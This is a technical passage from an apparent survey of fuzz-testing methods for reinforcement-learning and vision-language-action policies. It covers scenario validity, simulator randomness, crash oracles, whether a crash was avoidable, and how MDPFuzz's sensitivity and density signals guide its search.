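These percentages do not measure how often the policies fail in normal play, because the policy did not choose the actions that brought it to the boundary and might never go there by itself. In MDPFuzz, the policy's own decisions lead to every crash, so the result is easier to interpret, but the fuzzer depends on the policy to reach dangerous places. Boundary search also needs a limited set of actions and a task that a simple search can solve. For the walking robot, a tester would first have to reduce the continuous motor speeds to a few settings.

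### Keeping scenarios well-formed

A scenario is well-formed if the simulator can build it and the episode does not begin with a crash. Fuzzers check for this in three ways.

The simplest way to keep test scenarios valid is to set a legal range for each value. For ACAS Xu, Pang and colleagues limit all aircraft to 1,100 feet per second, and He and colleagues discard any mutated encounter with values outside the permitted ranges. In Mountain Car, Kang and colleagues mutate the car's starting position but keep its speed fixed, to rule out invalid starts such as standing still at the bottom of the valley.

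In CARLA, keeping values within their legal ranges does not guarantee a valid scenario, because two cars can still be put in the same place. Both teams that use the original format therefore let the simulator check each scenario. Pang et al. report that all their mutated scenarios passed, while He et al. discard any that fail.

As a third check, He et al. discard any CARLA scenario that begins with a collision. For the same reason, agents in Coop Navi start apart and at rest, and BipedalWalker starts on flat ground.

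A well-formed scenario can still make a crash unavoidable, for example by starting a car legally in a gap that is about to close. Kang and colleagues point out that the 66 numbers in their CARLA scenarios must satisfy many unwritten constraints, and that nobody can check every scenario individually. They therefore run a second policy on the same scenarios to judge whether a crash was avoidable.

### Randomness inside the simulator

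In CARLA, even a well-formed scenario can end in a collision in one run and not in the next. Each vehicle chooses its direction at random when it enters a junction, and Mazouni and Gotlieb know of no way to control all of the simulator's randomness.

Randomness makes crashes hard to reproduce. If a scenario leads to a crash in 30% of runs, a developer who repeats it once has a 70% chance of seeing no crash. Randomness can also mislead the search, because a lower reward may come from the other cars' random turns rather than the mutation.

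A common remedy is to fix the random seed, so that the simulator makes the same random choices every time. Mazouni and Gotlieb do this for BipedalWalker and for Lunar Lander, in which the policy has to land a spacecraft on the Moon. Lunar Lander usually varies both the landscape and the initial push on the spacecraft, but with a fixed seed the landscape stays the same and only the two numbers that describe the push can change. This space is so small that they could test 4 million evenly spaced pushes to map where the policy fails. However, the map covers only one landscape, and a policy that lands safely there may crash on another.

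Repeating each test keeps the random variation between runs. Tappler and colleagues run each test ten times and report the share of runs that fail. With ten runs, the chance of missing a crash that occurs 30% of the time falls to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. This takes ten times as many episodes, which is a serious burden in a slow simulator such as CARLA. Where the simulator allows it, a tester could also store a different random seed with each scenario, which would make every crash repeatable while still varying the landscape from one test to the next.

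### Errors in the mutation code

Mazouni and Gotlieb reviewed the original MDPFuzz code and found a small error that undermined these precautions. In the BipedalWalker code, the lines that ensure a mutated track differs from its parent were commented out, so they never ran. When Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the mutation repeatedly, it changed nothing 20% of the time.

In a deterministic simulator, these repeats only waste time. In a random one, an unchanged track may earn a lower reward on its second run, and the fuzzer would store it as a promising new seed. If the robot fell on that run, the fuzzer would record a crash for a track on which the policy had already succeeded. The practical effect seems to have been small for the walker, since correcting the error did not noticeably change its results.

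The errors in Coop Navi were more serious. The program should have stored a copy of each starting situation in the corpus, but it stored a reference to memory that the simulator updates as the agents move. By the end of the episode, the stored "start" had become the final state. The corpus therefore filled with situations in which the agents had already collided or reached their landmarks, and mutating such a state usually gives a very short episode. Many of the faulty version's tests were almost empty, which made it appear fast. The corrected program ran fewer than half as many tests in the same time.

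A second error affected the measurement of sensitivity, which MDPFuzz uses to decide which seeds to mutate. The program created a slightly altered scenario for comparison but never loaded it into the simulator. If Mazouni and Gotlieb had corrected only the first error, the program would have compared each scenario with itself and measured a sensitivity of zero.

The code reproduced the original findings for Coop Navi with these errors in place, but not after both were corrected. Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the errors were already present during the original experiments. Neither error stops the program, so a tester who looks only at the number of crashes could easily miss them. Comparing each mutated scenario with its parent would have revealed the first error, and checking that every stored seed was still a valid starting point would have revealed the problem in the Coop Navi corpus.

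### Scenarios with images and instructions

A vision-language-action policy controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the apple". Its test scenarios have to cover the scene's appearance and the wording of the instruction as well as object positions.

*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presented one of the first fuzzers for such policies. The fuzzer varies ten properties of a scene: the type, position and orientation of the objects the robot has to handle; the same three properties of distracting objects, plus their number; the brightness of the light; and the position and orientation of the camera. It builds each scene from random choices rather than by mutating earlier scenarios, and compares it with existing scenes to prevent duplicates.

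Some of its checks resemble those for cars and aircraft. In the main experiment, objects start at least 15 centimetres apart. The camera moves by at most 5 centimetres and turns by at most 5 degrees about each axis, so that the whole scene stays in view. Other checks depend on what the task means. A robot can put an apple on a plate but can hardly balance one on a ball, so Wang and colleagues listed unsuitable objects by hand. They also had the language model GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each task's instructions, and two of the researchers confirmed that the meaning had not changed.

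The study tested seven policies released between 2022 and 2024, and counted any unfinished task as a failure, even if nothing dangerous happened. When it repeated the successful runs under altered conditions, the policies succeeded again in 61% of runs with changed brightness and 34% with a moved camera. The policies were weak to begin with; the best picked up the right object in only 34% of scenes.

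More recent policies do much better on *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a fixed collection of altered robot tasks. *DIVA* (2026) lists what it contains:

| What varies | Examples of changes | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Position, direction, field of view | 1,599 |
| Robot | Starting pose of the arm | 1,550 |
| Instruction | Different wording for the same task | 1,537 |
| Lighting | Brightness, direction, colour, shadows | 1,142 |
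| Background | Scene and surface textures | 1,076 |
| Sensor noise | Distorted or degraded images | 1,601 |
| Objects | Distracting objects, displaced targets | 1,525 |

In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy that completed 97% of the standard tasks completed 80% of the variants without further training. It completed 95% of variants with changed lighting, 94% with a changed background, 84% with reworded instructions, 66% with a moved camera, and 61% with a different starting pose. The changes were not equally severe, so these figures do not rank the policy's weaknesses exactly, but the lowest score came from changing the physical starting state, which is what fuzzers such as MDPFuzz mutate.

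Two fuzzers from 2026 choose new scenarios according to earlier results. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower scenario format than VLATest, specifying one of seven objects, its position on the work surface and its orientation. Its fuzzer learns from completed runs which scenes are likely to fail. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tests agents that navigate buildings by following written instructions, and it uses these instructions as seeds. A language model writes the first ones from lists of the rooms and objects in a scanned building, and the fuzzer then mutates those that seem most likely to expose a failure.

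## What counts as a crash

A fuzzer runs too many episodes for anyone to watch, so it needs a fixed rule, called the oracle, to decide which episodes failed. Some studies count only collisions and falls as crashes, while others also count a car that arrives late. Few studies check whether a better policy could have prevented the failure.

### The oracle as a yes-or-no function

An oracle takes a trajectory τ = (s₀, s₁, s₂, …) and returns 1 if the episode failed and 0 if it did not. For BipedalWalker, Kang and colleagues use this rule:

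O(τ) = 1 if the robot falls in some state s_t with t ≤ 300; otherwise O(τ) = 0

Their rule for CARLA has two conditions:

O(τ) = 1 if the car collides in some state s_t with t ≤ 200, or if it reaches its destination in none of those states; otherwise O(τ) = 0

A failure counts as a crash only if it happens within the step limit. If the limit is 300 steps, a robot that falls at step 301 passes the test. Pang and colleagues chose a separate limit for each policy, such as 100 steps for one driving policy in CARLA and 200 for the other, and they suggest a higher limit for policies that rarely fail. Crash counts from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the limits match.

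Test results also depend on which events count as crashes. Pang et al. say that in CARLA they check for collisions with other vehicles or buildings, but the crash they illustrate is with a fence, so their program must detect more kinds of collision than they describe. He et al. mention hitting a pedestrian as an example of a crash, yet their rule for CARLA also lists only vehicles and buildings. A tester who copied the written rule exactly could build an oracle that misses collisions with pedestrians.

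### Catastrophes, missed goals, low rewards and poor actions

He et al. count only catastrophic events as failures. An episode whose cumulative reward falls below some threshold does not count unless something catastrophic also happens. This makes the results easy to interpret, since people rarely disagree about whether a robot has fallen. The drawback is that a policy can pass every test by doing nothing, for example by keeping a car parked.

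Kang and colleagues also count missed goals as crashes in CARLA and Mountain Car. Nothing catastrophic can happen in Mountain Car. The car fails if it has not passed position 0.5, near the hilltop, within 200 steps. MDPFuzz found an average of 5,861 "crashes" there in twelve hours, all of them timeouts. In CARLA, the policy under test failed in 7.2% of random scenarios, but this figure includes late arrivals as well as collisions, so it is not a collision rate.

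A third approach, used in Kang and colleagues' fuzzer AgentFuzz, labels an episode as failed if its total reward is below a preset threshold. This rule works in any environment that has a reward and doesn't require a list of dangerous events. However, very different outcomes can have similar totals. Suppose a walking robot loses 100 points for falling. If it falls after collecting 150 points, it finishes with 50, but a robot that shuffles forward slowly and stays upright may also finish with 50. With a threshold of 100, both fail, while a robot that falls after collecting 280 points finishes with 180 and passes.

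A reward threshold can also amount to a time limit. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on five simulated control tasks. In one of them, Acrobot, the policy swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height and loses one point per step until it succeeds. The paper counts a reward below −100 as a failure, which in effect means taking more than about 100 steps. Being slow at this task isn't dangerous, but the tests found an average of 1,184 "safety failures" in Acrobot, more than in the other four tasks combined.

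A suboptimal action is a single decision worse than the best one available. It is a poor basis for counting crashes because a policy can often recover from it, as Pang and colleagues showed in their forced-steering experiment. Individual actions matter later, when a tester wants to know which decision led to a crash.

### One drive under different rules

Suppose a car in CARLA comes up behind a broken-down van at step 120. The next lane is empty, but the policy keeps the car behind the van. At step 200, the car is undamaged but 40 metres short of its destination, and the policy has earned 60 points. Another policy would have overtaken the van, arrived on time and earned 100 points.

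| Rule | Verdict on this drive |
|---|---|
| Collisions only, as in CureFuzz | No crash |
| Collision or no arrival within 200 steps, as in the 2026 comparison of fuzzers | Crash |
| Total reward below a threshold of 70, as AgentFuzz might apply | Failure |
| Lower reward than another policy from the same start | Suboptimal |

Now suppose that the car drives well and earns 95 points, but loses 20 for hitting another vehicle just before it arrives. This is a crash under both rules that check for collisions. It is not a crash under the reward rule, because the reward of 75 is above the threshold, even though the collision is what most people would care about.

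Counting missed goals is reasonable, since a useful car has to arrive, but adding timeouts to collisions in a single total hides how dangerous the policy is. The simulator already reports both, so a tester can list them separately.

### Whether the policy was to blame

Even an undisputed collision may not be the policy's fault. Pang and colleagues found that many of their ACAS Xu crashes began in "dangerous" states, from which two aircraft will collide unless they turn. These crashes may still have been avoidable. ACAS Xu exists to command such turns, so these may be exactly the encounters in which it should be tested. Whether a crash counts against the policy depends on whether a turn could still have helped.

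A rough calculation gives the distance at which a collision becomes unavoidable. Suppose that two aircraft fly straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 1,100 feet per second, the highest speed the tests allow, and that coming within 500 feet counts as a collision. The system's strongest command turns its own aircraft by 3 degrees per second. At that rate, the aircraft needs a little over four seconds to move 500 feet sideways, and in that time the distance between the two shrinks by about 9,200 feet. This is therefore the shortest starting distance from which an immediate turn can prevent the collision.

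Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, criticise earlier testing research for assuming that a well-designed system can always avoid failure. They give a definition that drops this assumption. Let P_π(s) be the probability that policy π crashes when it starts from scenario *s*, and let P*(s) be the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve from there. The policy is at fault in *s* if

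P_π(s) > P*(s)

In a deterministic simulator, both probabilities are either 0 or 1, so a crash is avoidable if at least one other policy would not crash from the same scenario.

When the simulator involves chance, estimating P_π(s) takes many runs. Eniser and colleagues therefore also use a definition that needs less computation. It fixes the random seed and counts a crash as avoidable if some other policy succeeds with the same seed. This can penalize a policy for bad luck. Suppose that passing an obstacle on the left leads to a collision in 1% of runs, and passing on the right in 10%. Going left is the better choice, but with an unlucky seed, a car going left crashes when one going right would have got through. The fixed-seed definition counts that crash as avoidable, even though no driver could have known in advance that going right was safer in that run.

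Either way, nobody can try every possible policy. Each practical method looks for evidence that a better one exists.

### Testing a stronger policy on the same scenario

Kang and colleagues run a second, independently trained policy from every scenario in which the tested policy failed. They keep the failure only if this validation policy completes the task. Their validation policy for each environment is the available one with the lowest failure rate in random testing.

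| Environment | Failure rate of tested policy | Failure rate of validation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1.1% | 0% |
| BipedalWalker | 1.6% | 0% |
| CARLA | 7.2% | 2.5% |

If the simulator is deterministic, one success by the validation policy proves that the failure was avoidable. If the validation policy also fails, a third policy might still have succeeded, so the method misses every weakness that the two policies share. For example, if neither policy has learned to brake early enough in heavy rain, the tester discards the resulting crashes as unavoidable.

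In CARLA, the check could discard about a third of the failures (2.5 of every 7.2) if the validation policy failed only in scenarios where the tested policy also failed. Some of the discarded failures might really be unavoidable. The validation policy's 2.5% failure rate comes from random scenarios, and the policy may fail more often in the difficult ones that a fuzzer selects.

The check also depends on what counts as success for the validation policy. If success means completing the task on time, a validation policy that stops safely in front of an obstacle but arrives late has failed. The tester then discards the tested policy's collision, even though the validation policy avoided it. To judge collisions alone, the tester should require the validation policy only to avoid a collision.

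### Testing the policy on an easier version

Eniser and colleagues avoid the need for a second policy by adapting metamorphic testing, a technique for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether the output changes as expected. For a policy, the rule is that making a task easier should not cause a crash.

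The clearest example is Highway, a simple driving game in which a car has to get through traffic on a two-lane road. Suppose the policy reaches the end of the road in scenario *s*. The tester then removes one of the cars ahead to make an easier scenario *t*, and the policy crashes. The crash must have been avoidable, because the policy could have driven as if the missing car were still there.

They say that *t* relaxes *s* if every policy for *s* has a counterpart for *t* that succeeds whenever the original would have. It follows that the best possible policy does at least as well in *t* as in *s*. If the tested policy does worse in *t*, then

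P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P_π(s) < P_π(t)

This chain shows that P_π(t) is greater than P*(t), so the policy is at fault in *t*. The proof does not require knowing the best policy.

The testing program usually starts with a scenario in which the policy crashed and looks for a harder version that the policy survives. It tries up to 500 versions, each with one small change, such as an extra car, a higher lunar surface or rougher ground for the walking robot. Large changes would be less useful, because a policy that crashes in the original scenario is unlikely to survive a much harder one. The program can also start with a scenario that the policy solved and look for easier versions in which the policy crashes, which exposes many additional failures.

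Highway is small enough that the true answer can be computed. With fixed random seeds, the method confirmed an average of 71.2 of 79.8 avoidable crashes. A rival rule, under which the policy should choose the same action in the easier scenario, confirmed 40.3. When Eniser and colleagues compared crash probabilities instead, their method reported 553.2 faulty scenarios, and the exact calculation gave 588.7.

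Chance may have inflated this last, nearly perfect result, because the program estimated each probability from only 50 runs. Suppose a policy already does as well as possible and crashes in 30% of runs, both in the original scenario and in slightly harder ones. Random variation alone would make a harder version look safer in almost half of the comparisons, and the program has 500 attempts to find one, so a false alarm is close to certain. Eniser and colleagues leave proper confidence bounds to future work.

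In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a stricter comparison in a later form of the method, which looks for low rewards instead of crashes. They run the policy several times on the easier and harder versions of a situation, pair the runs, and report a problem only if the easier version earns less in every pair. If the two versions were equally good, the easier one would earn less in all of five pairs only about 3% of the time.

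The 2022 experiments in Lunar Lander also show that a simple crash count can be misleading, because a search for alternatives found that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable. However, the test states came from random walks of up to 25 steps, most of them with random actions. Such walks can put the spacecraft in a position that its own policy would never have reached and where a crash is unavoidable. The share of unavoidable failures may therefore be much lower for fuzzers that change only the start of an episode.

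The method misses a weakness if the policy also fails in all the harder versions the method tries. A policy that cannot cope with stairs will fall on both low and high stairs, so comparing the two will not show that a better walker could have climbed them. The tester also has to be sure that the easier version really is easier. In Highway, the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes, so removing one does not affect the rest. In a more realistic simulator, a driver stuck behind the removed car might speed up and create a new danger.

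### Searching for a safe alternative

Where an exact model of the environment exists, a program can search for a better policy directly. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) summarises a framework for this that Steinmetz and colleagues introduced in 2022. A policy has a value in each state, such as the length of its route to the goal, and the tester counts any difference between this and the best achievable value as a fault. But calculating the best value means solving the original task perfectly, and if that were practical, nobody would need a learned policy. In 2023, Eisenhut and colleagues therefore developed tests that can prove some faults without finding the best solution.

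Jain and colleagues apply the framework to safety, which makes the search easier. They don't need the best route, only one that avoids catastrophe. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid every catastrophic state from there, whatever chance does. Their most successful algorithm, TarjanSafe, checks this as follows:

1. If the state is catastrophic, it is unsafe. If it is a goal, it is safe.
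2. Otherwise, try the available actions one by one.
3. For each action, check every state that could follow. If any of them is unsafe, reject the action.
4. If a path leads back to a state that the search is still checking, accept the loop for the time being, since a policy that circles for ever never crashes.
5. If one action survives these checks, the state is safe. If none does, it is unsafe.

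The search settled almost all test states in a fraction of a second. A variant allows the alternative policy to differ from the tested one only a limited number of times per run. If one change is enough, a developer knows that correcting a single decision would have prevented the crash. The limit made it harder to confirm that a state was safe, because many safe alternatives rely on loops, and a loop can repeat the change any number of times.

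This method produces a proof, but it needs a formal description of every action and every possible outcome, which CARLA doesn't provide. The test problems included sliding-tile puzzles, pole balancing and a truck that must not drive off either end of a line. The safe alternative may also be useless, because a car that circles a car park indefinitely counts as safe. Kang and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they accept that a collision was avoidable only if their validation policy arrives on time.

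### Learning a reference policy from the tests

Training a strong validation policy from scratch can take weeks, so He, Shi and colleagues train one on recordings of earlier tests. In their method, DELTA, the fuzzer CureFuzz first tests the original policy for two hours and stores every trajectory. They then train a new policy, the challenger, on these trajectories with offline reinforcement learning, without running the simulator again. A second fuzzer runs both policies from the same starting situations and reports each situation in which the challenger earns more reward.

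A challenger can earn a higher reward without avoiding a crash. In these experiments, any gain in reward counted as an "optimality bug", so a challenger in Mountain Car exposed one by reaching the top one step earlier. The method found about 2,500 of these bugs per environment on average. To find avoidable crashes, a tester would have to select the cases in which the original policy crashed and the challenger did not. The challenger would then serve as a validation policy that needs little compute.

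A challenger trained on another policy's recorded runs can outperform that policy because the recordings contain both successes and failures, and the challenger can combine good parts of different runs. On average, the challengers performed about as well as the originals. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, the challenger from the training method that exposed the most problems scored 3,204 points, compared with 3,162 for the original.

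The challenger with the best average score was not always the most useful. In Mountain Car, one training method produced a slightly faster challenger than another (an average reward of −126.6 against −128.2) but exposed only 2,144 problems, compared with 3,752. A challenger has to do well in the situations where the tested policy does badly, and its average score is a poor measure of that.

The main weakness of this approach is that the challenger learns only from what the tested policy did, so it probably inherits many of the policy's blind spots. If the policy crashed in every recorded drive on a wet road, the recordings contain no example of driving on one without crashing. He, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on thorough earlier testing. An independently trained validation policy takes more work to produce but is less likely to share the tested policy's blind spots.

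### Finding the decision that caused the crash

Knowing that a crash was avoidable is not enough for a developer to identify what went wrong. If a car accelerates into a wall, a better policy could have prevented the crash from any earlier point in the drive, including when the car turned a corner 27 steps before. Jain and colleagues therefore define a fault as a decision made in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one, where no policy can guarantee avoiding the catastrophe.

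Suppose a car travels towards a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second and makes ten decisions per second. It has no room to swerve and needs 25 metres to stop. The policy maintains the car's speed when the lorry is 30, 28, 26 and 24 metres away, and then brakes. Braking at 26 metres would prevent the crash, but braking at 24 metres is too late. The fault is the decision to keep going at 26 metres, although nothing unusual happens at that moment.

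To find such decisions, the program works backwards from the crash and checks whether each state was safe, storing the results to avoid repeating calculations. In a deterministic environment, an avoidable crash has exactly one fault, because a policy that has entered an unsafe state can never return to a safe one. Where chance plays a part, a lucky outcome can bring the policy back to safety, and it may then make another fatal decision. In the experiments, TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost always just one. In the remaining runs, either the starting state was already unsafe or the search did not finish.

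A fault marks the last decision that could still have guaranteed safety, but the underlying problem may have begun earlier. In the lorry example, the policy may have failed to recognise the lorry from 100 metres away. A developer who looks only at the decision at 26 metres might correct the braking when the camera is the source of the problem.

The definition also considers only the worst case. If an oncoming car could swerve across the road at any time, even with a tiny probability, no state on that road is safe, so no decision there can count as a fault, including one that raises the risk of a collision from 1% to 90%. A definition based on probabilities would be more useful for traffic.

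A tester without a formal model could approximate the backward search with a validation policy if the simulator can restore earlier states. The tester would return to different points in the recorded run, let the validation policy take over, and look for the last point from which it avoids the crash. The tester could search a run of 300 steps in about nine attempts by halving the interval each time. The result would be only an estimate, because the validation policy might fail from a state that a better policy could have survived.

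### Crashes that happen only some of the time

Chance also weakens the evidence from a validation policy. Suppose two policies each crash in 30% of runs from the same scenario. If each runs once, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that the tested policy crashes and the validation policy does not. The crash then looks avoidable, even though neither policy is better.

Repeating the runs enough times solves this problem. Suppose the tested policy crashes in 30% of runs and the best possible policy in 10%. With 50 runs of each, a tester would expect about 15 crashes from the tested policy and 5 from the best one, which is usually enough to see a difference. With five runs of each, the expected numbers are 1.5 and 0.5, which are too close to tell apart.

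He, Shi and colleagues run each policy five times in a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind. They use a statistical test to compare the rewards, and report a problem if a difference at least as large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Rewards carry more information than a yes-or-no crash verdict, so five runs can reveal a large difference. But if the fuzzer applies the test to thousands of scenarios, it will raise false alarms in almost one in twenty of those where the policies are equally good. So some of the 88 problems the method found on average in this environment may be due to chance.

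In Kang and colleagues' CARLA experiments, random testing ran about 2,400 scenarios in twelve hours, or one every 18 seconds. At that speed, 50 runs of each policy would take half an hour for a single scenario. A tester with hundreds of crashes would have time to do this for only some of them, and might first repeat each crash a few times to find those that occur in nearly every run.

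## How the search chooses the next scenario

In every cycle, a policy fuzzer decides which seed to mutate and whether to keep the result as a new seed. Crashes alone are a poor basis for either decision, because a good policy crashes so rarely that most tests would provide no information. Fuzzers therefore calculate other signals from each episode, such as a drop in reward or an unfamiliar trajectory. These signals take time to compute, and each can steer the search toward scenarios that don't lead to crashes.

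### MDPFuzz step by step

MDPFuzz uses three signals. Sensitivity decides which seeds the fuzzer mutates most often, while cumulative reward and trajectory density decide which new scenarios it keeps. Pang and colleagues give this procedure:

1. Set up a density model with random parameters. It will estimate how common a trajectory is among those seen so far.
2. Draw random scenarios for two hours. Run the policy on each one and record the cumulative reward *r* and the trajectory's density *p*. Run it again from a slightly altered copy to measure sensitivity. Store the scenario in the corpus with all three numbers.
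3. Pick a seed from the corpus, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
4. Mutate the seed and run the policy from the new scenario.
5. Calculate the density of the new trajectory. If it is below a threshold τ, update the density model, so that similar trajectories will count as more common from now on.
6. If the oracle detects a crash, add the scenario to the list of crashes and go back to step 3.
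7. Otherwise, keep the scenario as a new seed if its reward is lower than its parent's or its density is below τ. Measure the sensitivity of every new seed. Discard all other scenarios.
8. Go back to step 3 until twelve hours have passed, then return the list of crashes.

A scenario that crashes in step 6 does not enter the corpus, so the fuzzer never mutates it. The fuzzer can still pick the parent again and produce almost the same crash. In step 2, the published procedure does not apply the oracle to the initial random scenarios, so some seeds may already lead to a crash, and a small mutation of such a seed will often lead to another.

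### Sensitivity and the choice of seed

Sensitivity measures how much the reward changes when the scenario changes slightly:

sensitivity = |r − r′| / ‖Δs‖

Here *r* is the reward from the original scenario, *r′* is the reward after a small random change Δs, and ‖Δs‖ is the size of that change. Dividing by the size prevents a seed from scoring highly just because its random change was large. The table shows an invented corpus of three seeds.

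| Seed | r | r′ | ‖Δs‖ | Sensitivity | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 68 | 2 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 200 | 206 | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| C | 150 | 149 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The sensitivities add up to 10, so the fuzzer picks seed A with probability 6/10. Seed B has the second-highest chance even though its reward rose, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. The fuzzer treats a large change in reward in either direction as a sign that the policy's behaviour is unstable in that scenario, and that another small change to the scenario might cause a crash. The choice does not depend on the reward itself, so a seed with a very low reward is rarely picked if its sensitivity is low.

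The measurement is rough because it uses only one random change. In CARLA, the result depends on whether the few vehicles near the tested car happen to move in a way that matters. For the walking robot, the size of a change means little because the scenario encodes the four ground types as the numbers 0 to 3. These numbers are only labels, but replacing type 0 with type 3 counts as a change three times as large as replacing it with type 1.

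A seed with a sensitivity of exactly zero stays in the corpus but is never selected. In a deterministic simulator, this happens if the random change affects a stretch of ground that the robot doesn't reach before the step limit, because the two rewards are then identical.

One very sensitive seed can take up much of MDPFuzz's search. If 99 seeds have a sensitivity of 6 and one has a sensitivity of 600, the fuzzer picks that one about half the time. MDPFuzz measures a seed's sensitivity only when the seed enters the corpus and doesn't lower it after many fruitless mutations, unlike the software fuzzers that favour rare paths. Kang and colleagues warn that guiding the search by sensitivity can trap MDPFuzz in a local optimum, a region where it keeps finding small improvements while better regions lie elsewhere.

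### The density of a trajectory

A lower reward often means that the policy is closer to failure, but it can also have a harmless cause. For example, a car stuck in a queue earns little reward but is in no danger. If the fuzzer kept only scenarios with falling rewards, it could spend hours producing longer and longer queues. MDPFuzz therefore also keeps scenarios that lead to unusual trajectories.

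To recognise unusual trajectories, Pang and colleagues fit a probability distribution to the earlier trajectories and calculate its density at the new one. They wanted the time per check to stay the same however long the campaign runs. The more obvious method, comparing the new trajectory with all earlier ones, slows down as trajectories accumulate. When they timed it for a driving policy in CARLA, with trajectories of 100 states and 17 numbers per state, checking one trajectory took 5 seconds with 100 stored trajectories, 54 seconds with 1,000 and 157 seconds with 3,000.

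A distribution over whole trajectories would need 1,700 dimensions in this example, far too many to estimate from a few thousand runs. The Markov property makes the problem smaller. Any joint density can be written as a chain in which each state depends on everything before it:

p(s₀, s₁, s₂, …) = p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀) · p(s₂ | s₀, s₁) · …

In a Markov decision process with a fixed policy, the next state depends only on the present one, so p(s₂ | s₀, s₁) is the same as p(s₂ | s₁). By the definition of conditional probability, each factor is also a ratio:

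p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ) = p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

Together, these steps give the density that MDPFuzz calculates, with one factor for each step of the episode:

p(trajectory) = p(s₀) · ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

The fuzzer now needs only two distributions, one over single states (17 dimensions) and one over pairs of consecutive states (34 dimensions). The derivation is exact only if *s* is the full state, but fuzzers usually record only what the policy observes, so the formula is an approximation in practice.

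### Two Gaussian mixtures

MDPFuzz estimates both distributions with Gaussian mixture models. A Gaussian is the familiar bell curve, extended to many dimensions, and a mixture adds several of them together:

p(s) = φ₁ N(s | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ_K N(s | μ_K, Σ_K)

Each component *k* has a centre μ_k, a matrix Σ_k that describes its width and tilt, and a weight φ_k. With enough components, a mixture can approximate any smooth distribution. Pang and colleagues use *K* = 10 components as a compromise between accuracy and computing time.

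For the walking robot, one component might cover the states of a steady stride and another the states just after a step down. The mixture for pairs also captures how the robot moves between states. An upright posture and a steep forward lean may each be common, but if the robot rarely passes from one to the other in a single step, that pair has a low density. This makes the ratio in the formula small, so the trajectory counts as unusual.

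### Updating the mixtures with DynEM

The standard way to fit a Gaussian mixture is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which component each data point belongs to and refitting the components to their points. Each iteration uses the whole data set, so a fuzzer that refitted the mixtures after every new trajectory would get slower as trajectories accumulated.

DynEM, the running version in MDPFuzz, does not store old trajectories. For each component, it keeps three running averages, which contain all the information needed to recover the weight, the centre and the spread. When a new state *X* arrives, the program calculates a weight *w*, which is larger the better the component fits *X*, and updates the averages:

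G₀ ← γw + (1 − γ)G₀

G₁ ← γwX + (1 − γ)G₁

G₂ ← γwXXᵀ + (1 − γ)G₂

This γ is an update rate, set to 0.01, not the discount factor of the same name. Suppose a state is one number, a component is centred at 10 with G₀ = 1, and a state of 20 arrives with *w* = 1. The centre then moves to 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.1.

Pang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a trajectory whose density is 0.008. This is below the threshold τ = 0.01, so the fuzzer keeps the scenario and updates the mixtures, which raises the trajectory's density to 0.048. A later scenario with a very similar trajectory will have a density above the threshold, and the fuzzer will keep it only if its reward is lower than its parent's.

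The update rate also determines how quickly earlier trajectories lose their influence on the model. If every state had a weight of 1, the 100 states of a single trajectory would reduce that influence to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its previous value, and three such trajectories would reduce it to 5%. An old trajectory could then count as new again, and the fuzzer would return to a region it had already searched.

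The released program updates the mixtures with fewer states than the published algorithm does. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that it passes only the first state of a trajectory to the single-state mixture and a tenth of the states to the mixture for pairs. Pang and colleagues told them that this was a good compromise between speed and accuracy, and that the mixtures were not powerful enough to estimate long sequences.

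### Densities near zero or infinity

In their replication, Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most values were close to either zero or infinity. The example with 0.008 and 0.048 instead suggests a smooth scale on which 0.01 is a sensible threshold.

A probability density has no upper limit because it isn't a probability. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 peaks at about 4, although the area under it is 1. The trajectory formula multiplies many such values, so modest differences at each step can make the product extremely large or extremely small. In an episode of 100 states, 99 ratios of 2 give about 6 × 10²⁹, and 99 ratios of 0.5 give about 2 × 10⁻³⁰. The result also depends on the units, since measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 100 at every step.

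This explains why the exact threshold hardly matters. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried τ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and saw no substantial difference. It also makes the density more of a yes-or-no test than a measure of novelty. If nearly all trajectories in an environment have densities near zero, the fuzzer keeps almost everything and the corpus fills with ordinary scenarios. If nearly all the densities are huge, the fuzzer never adds a seed on the basis of density, and only the reward guides the search.

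The released program partly fixes this problem by replacing every ratio above 1 with 1, a step missing from the published formula. Mazouni and Gotlieb take this cap to be a deliberate simplification that treats densities as probabilities. The cap can change whether a trajectory counts as new. Suppose that p(s₀) is 1 and that, of the 99 ratios, 89 are 2 and ten are 0.5. The formula gives about 6 × 10²³, so the trajectory counts as familiar. With the cap, only the ten small ratios affect the product, which falls to 0.001, and the fuzzer keeps the scenario as new. Capping removes the very large values, but it also makes any long trajectory with a few slightly unusual steps look new.

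### What MDPFuzz costs per test

The fuzzer runs one episode for each test and a second episode to measure sensitivity for each scenario it keeps. It also evaluates 1 + 2*M* densities for a trajectory of *M* states, or 201 for an episode of 100 states, and each evaluation involves ten components. Pang and colleagues measured the density calculation at 0.25 seconds per trajectory in their CARLA example, regardless of corpus size.

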